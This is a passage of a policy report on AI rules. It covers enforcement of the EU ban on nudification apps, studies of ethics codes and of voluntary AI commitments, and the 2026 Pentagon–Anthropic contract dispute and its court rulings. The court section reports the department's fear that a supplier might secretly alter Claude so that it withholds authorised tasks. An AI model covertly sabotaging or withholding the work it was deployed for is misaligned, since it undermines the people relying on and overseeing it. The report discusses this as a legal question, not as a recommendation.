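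App stores and advertising platforms had their own rules before the ban. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch centre that works against online abuse, found no apps made for nudification in Apple's and Google's stores in November 2025, although Google's search engine led directly to lists of nudification websites. Two months later the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, counted 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make people in photos appear undressed. Many were marketed as general image editors, and both companies removed some of the apps. Meta blocked searches for "nudify" and sued one advertiser.

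The websites had more than four months' notice of the deadline, but on the morning of 2 December nine of the ten most visited were still open to people in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). The ten had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Testers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person. No site rejected it, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. At least two sites passed photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download, and several relied on services from Cloudflare and Google. The one site that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*, 2026).

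One day is too short to judge a ban. The test also could not prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the picture showed none. Regulators will face the same problem. The sites ask users to confirm that the person pictured has consented. To show from outside that this check is a sham, an inspector would need to upload a photo of someone who has not consented, which would repeat the abuse. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either examine how the sites process images or set up a protected way to test the sites with real photos donated for the purpose.

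The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that on the ban's first day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the apps from spreading. It asked under the Digital Services Act, which already bound the platforms. National authorities share enforcement of the ban itself, and some countries were not ready. Austria had not named an authority, according to the Austrian Greens (Grüne (2026)), and Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier.

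The American Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, but did not ban the tools that make them. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, note that Britain now has a 48-hour rule too, while the EU has no fixed deadline. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 to sexual deepfakes, 46 of them women. Eight of the women appeared in manipulated images that were online at the time, and 22 members had pages that connected their biography or portrait to a nudification tool. Most of the harm came from small sites, often offshore, to which the EU's strictest platform duties do not apply.

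Britain has also been legislating against the tools themselves, according to Digital Watch, and ministers planned guidance for internet providers on blocking sites that refuse to comply. Blocking would affect operators who ignore fines, though users can get around the blocks.

Officials have used existing law to close some of these sites. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites under California's unfair competition law and other laws. By the middle of 2025 ten had gone offline or become unreachable from California. The largest website for sharing deepfake pornography, MrDeepfakes, also closed in May 2025, days after Congress passed the Take It Down Act. Its closure notice cited the withdrawal of a service provider. It is unknown whether the provider was reacting to the vote, but sites that ignore regulators still need hosting and payment companies,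 which have more to lose than the sites do.

### Developers and rules without penalties

A declaration aimed at AI firms also has to influence the people who write the software. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of ethics of the ACM, the main American association for computing, has a similar influence. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving decisions such as whether to report a flaw. The answers of participants who had first seen the code did not differ significantly from those of the others.

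The code is a professional text with vague duties, the participants saw it briefly, and their choices were hypothetical, so a specific legal ban might do better. However, David Gray Widder and colleagues (2023) later surveyed 115 people working in software and interviewed 21, and found that many had ethical concerns about their work but felt they lacked the power to act on them. A restated rule would help them only if they could show it to a manager, as a man who wanted to refuse a duel could point to the law against duelling.

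Companies have an uneven record on their own promises. Starting in 2023, sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect their weights, the files needed to run a stolen copy. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

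These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose it also gets zero. They also don't show whether the promises caused the compliance, since several of the companies were already testing models before 2023. The differences between commitments are more informative. Companies did worst on the commitments that outsiders could least easily check, as Geisinger and Stein's theory of esteem predicts.

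Under American consumer law, a company that misleads customers about its own practices may be liable for deception. A commitment with no legal force of its own can therefore become evidence in a case, and breaking it can lead to a penalty. This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit, with fines for those that don't. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. They found audits from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and each employer judges that for itself. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or has no covered tool, so the city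 has few obvious targets for fines.

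## Military contracts: writing existing law into the terms of AI supply

A customer that does not intend to break the law should lose nothing by signing a contract that forbids breaking it. In February 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, refused to keep two limits on its use of Anthropic's model Claude. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, implied that they were unnecessary, writing that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans "(which is illegal)" or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not drop either limit. Neither side would have had much reason to fight over redundant limits, yet both did, even though the dispute did both considerable harm.

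### What each side wanted

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic top secret clearance after an 18-month check and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

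That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction, and the company agreed to drop all but the two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the clause, and said he would otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

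Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander has good reason not to want to depend on such a call during an operation. AFPI, a think tank close to President Trump, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

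Michael also told CBS News that the department had offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing. Anthropic replied that the offer included legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards. The department was thus willing to restate the law in the contract but would not accept a limit that applied whatever the law said.

Anthropic did not argue that the two uses were already illegal. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he accepted that some mass surveillance may be legal today because the law had "not yet caught up" with AI. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable to choose targets without endangering soldiers and civilians. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with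 the department to make the models more reliable. He also accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic later added that its limits concerned broad areas of use, and that it did not want to take part in operational decisions.

### Whether the uses were already illegal

Parnell's parenthetical claim is true of some surveillance. An agency generally needs a court order to tap an American's phone inside the United States, and officials who do it without one can go to prison. But American law has no offence called "mass surveillance", and several practices that most people would call that are lawful or arguably lawful.

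Buying data is the clearest example, and the one Amodei gave. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read that ruling as covering location data that brokers sell commercially. The National Security Agency has also confirmed buying records of Americans' internet use. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a warrant for many such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it. The volume of this data gave people some protection, because analysts could never read it all by hand. Amodei argued that AI can assemble the scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

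The surveillance statutes have exceptions too. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires a court order to target someone in the United States. In 2008 Congress let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and this collection also picks up messages from Americans who write to them. Much collection outside the United States falls under Executive Order 12333, which a president can amend alone. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 keeps the army out of domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution authorises it, as Congress does in the Insurrection Act.

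The claim that the contract terms only repeat existing law is weakest for autonomous weapons. Parnell said the department did not want them, but he did not say they were illegal. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

In this report's terms, Anthropic's surveillance limit restated the law on warrantless wiretaps, clarified it on bought data (or extended it, if the agencies' reading is right), and extended it where Congress had made exceptions. The weapons limit also extended the law. In the memorandum he wrote on 2 March to justify action against the company, Michael likewise complained that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". His complaint is consistent with Parnell's statement only if the limits would have blocked things the department could lawfully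 do but did not plan to do.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claims the same two red lines and adds a third, against automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. The contract wording it published ties each to existing law.

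OpenAI's contract lets the department use its models "for all lawful purposes". It bars the department from letting them direct autonomous weapons independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of authorities that includes Executive Order 12333, so OpenAI has little ground to object to monitoring that one of those authorities permits. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, concluded that the published text did not give OpenAI a free-standing right, like Anthropic's, to prohibit lawful uses.

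After several days of criticism, the two sides added wording on 2 March that the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking with personal data it has bought. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

The sentence on bought data does more than restate existing law, because it settles a question for this product that Congress and the courts had left open. Three days after the talks with Anthropic broke down, the department accepted a written limit from a competitor on the same practice Amodei had used as his example. But the new wording still begins with "consistent with applicable laws", and the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for data on Americans that an agency collects while looking for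 someone else.

The two sides also disagree about whether later changes in the law would affect the contract. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the department would have to follow them even if it later loosened them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), by two critics who founded a legal technology company, questions this. The published wording gives OpenAI limited support. It dates the weapons directive to 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence that limits autonomous weapons has no date, and a court could read "Department policy" there as the policy in force when someone uses the system. Lawyers who want to freeze a rule usually write that it applies as it stood on the day of signing. OpenAI published only excerpts, so another clause may say this.

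OpenAI relied more on its control of the system than on the contract's wording. It runs the models on cloud servers with its own filters, and staff with security clearance work alongside the military. It says this lets it check whether anyone crosses the red lines, and that drones and other weapons could not carry its models on board. Lin found that Anthropic's military usage policy, by contrast, was "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the department used Claude. Amodei nevertheless dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal message, for which he apologised after it leaked. Outsiders cannot determine who was right about the filters.

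### The designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal determination followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael e-mailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on contract language.

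Anthropic told the court that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about doing business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

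| | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose tampering counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Other measures under review | Trump's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
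| Was the fear of tampering reasonable? | No | Yes |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that openly refusing contract terms is not the covert sabotage that the 2010 law addresses. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could switch off Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version.

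The majority in Washington accepted that second fear. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority found no breach of the 2018 Act or the Constitution, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

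Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders under different laws. Together they let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but Lin's ruling stops the government from enforcing the wider bans. The rulings differ partly because the 2018 Act does not require the supplier to be an adversary. The judges, considering the same dispute, also disagreed about whether the department had grounds to fear tampering and whether the Constitution limited how it could respond. Neither decision binds the other court.

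On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by then.

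Neither case turned on whether the surveillance or the weapons would have been illegal.

### What a contract term adds to existing law

A supplier whose contract restates existing law can object to a breach in its own right, which few others can do. People under secret surveillance seldom know it, and in 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the 2008 surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. A supplier can point to the contract term and threaten to end the contract without having to show that it was spied on.

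That right does little for a supplier that doesn't know how a customer uses its product, and a supplier that cannot see this has to ask. An Anthropic executive asked another of the department's software suppliers about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Anthropic took no step to stop it. Michael's memorandum still listed the question among the reasons for treating the company as a threat.

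A contract term can also keep a rule in force after the government changes its mind. In January, Hegseth needed only a memorandum to change the department's policy on AI contracts, but he could not remove Anthropic's limits the same way. He had to negotiate, and then threaten the company while newspapers covered the dispute. As with Finland and the Mine Ban Treaty, the commitment made the change slower and more visible but did not prevent it.

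The protection lasts only as long as the contract, and it covers one company's product. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and Lin and the D.C. Circuit both left the department free to use them. Officials were switching quickly, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A developer that is alone in insisting on the two limits can expect to lose the business to a rival. If every leading developer insisted on them, the department would have to accept them or do without the best models. OpenAI asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies, which might have given them a common standard, though a weaker one than Anthropic wanted.

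The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for a developer to be the first to ask for terms stricter than existing law. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the range of conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A developer that reads the ruling this way may ask only for clauses that repeat the law, which the department has shown it will sign.

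### What the dispute leaves unknown about use

The fight is good evidence that neither side thought the limits were redundant, but both also had other motives. Trump called Anthropic a "woke" company, and Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The months of negotiation before 27 February are therefore better evidence about the value of the terms than the punishment that followed. Anthropic also had a reason to hold out even if the terms would never have changed what the military did, because it had a reputation for safety to protect.

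Nothing in the court record shows that the department used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, or that it planned to. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. He would have seen the same thing if the department had never wanted the forbidden uses, or if the terms had quietly deterred officials from them. He would also have seen it if officials had ignored the terms, because Anthropic could not see how the department used the model.

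A comparison with the suppliers that accepted "all lawful purposes" could in principle help distinguish these possibilities, but it would require records of what the military did with each model. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how journalists at The Intercept had to sue to get even the contracts. Much of the work the department moved away from Claude is also classified.
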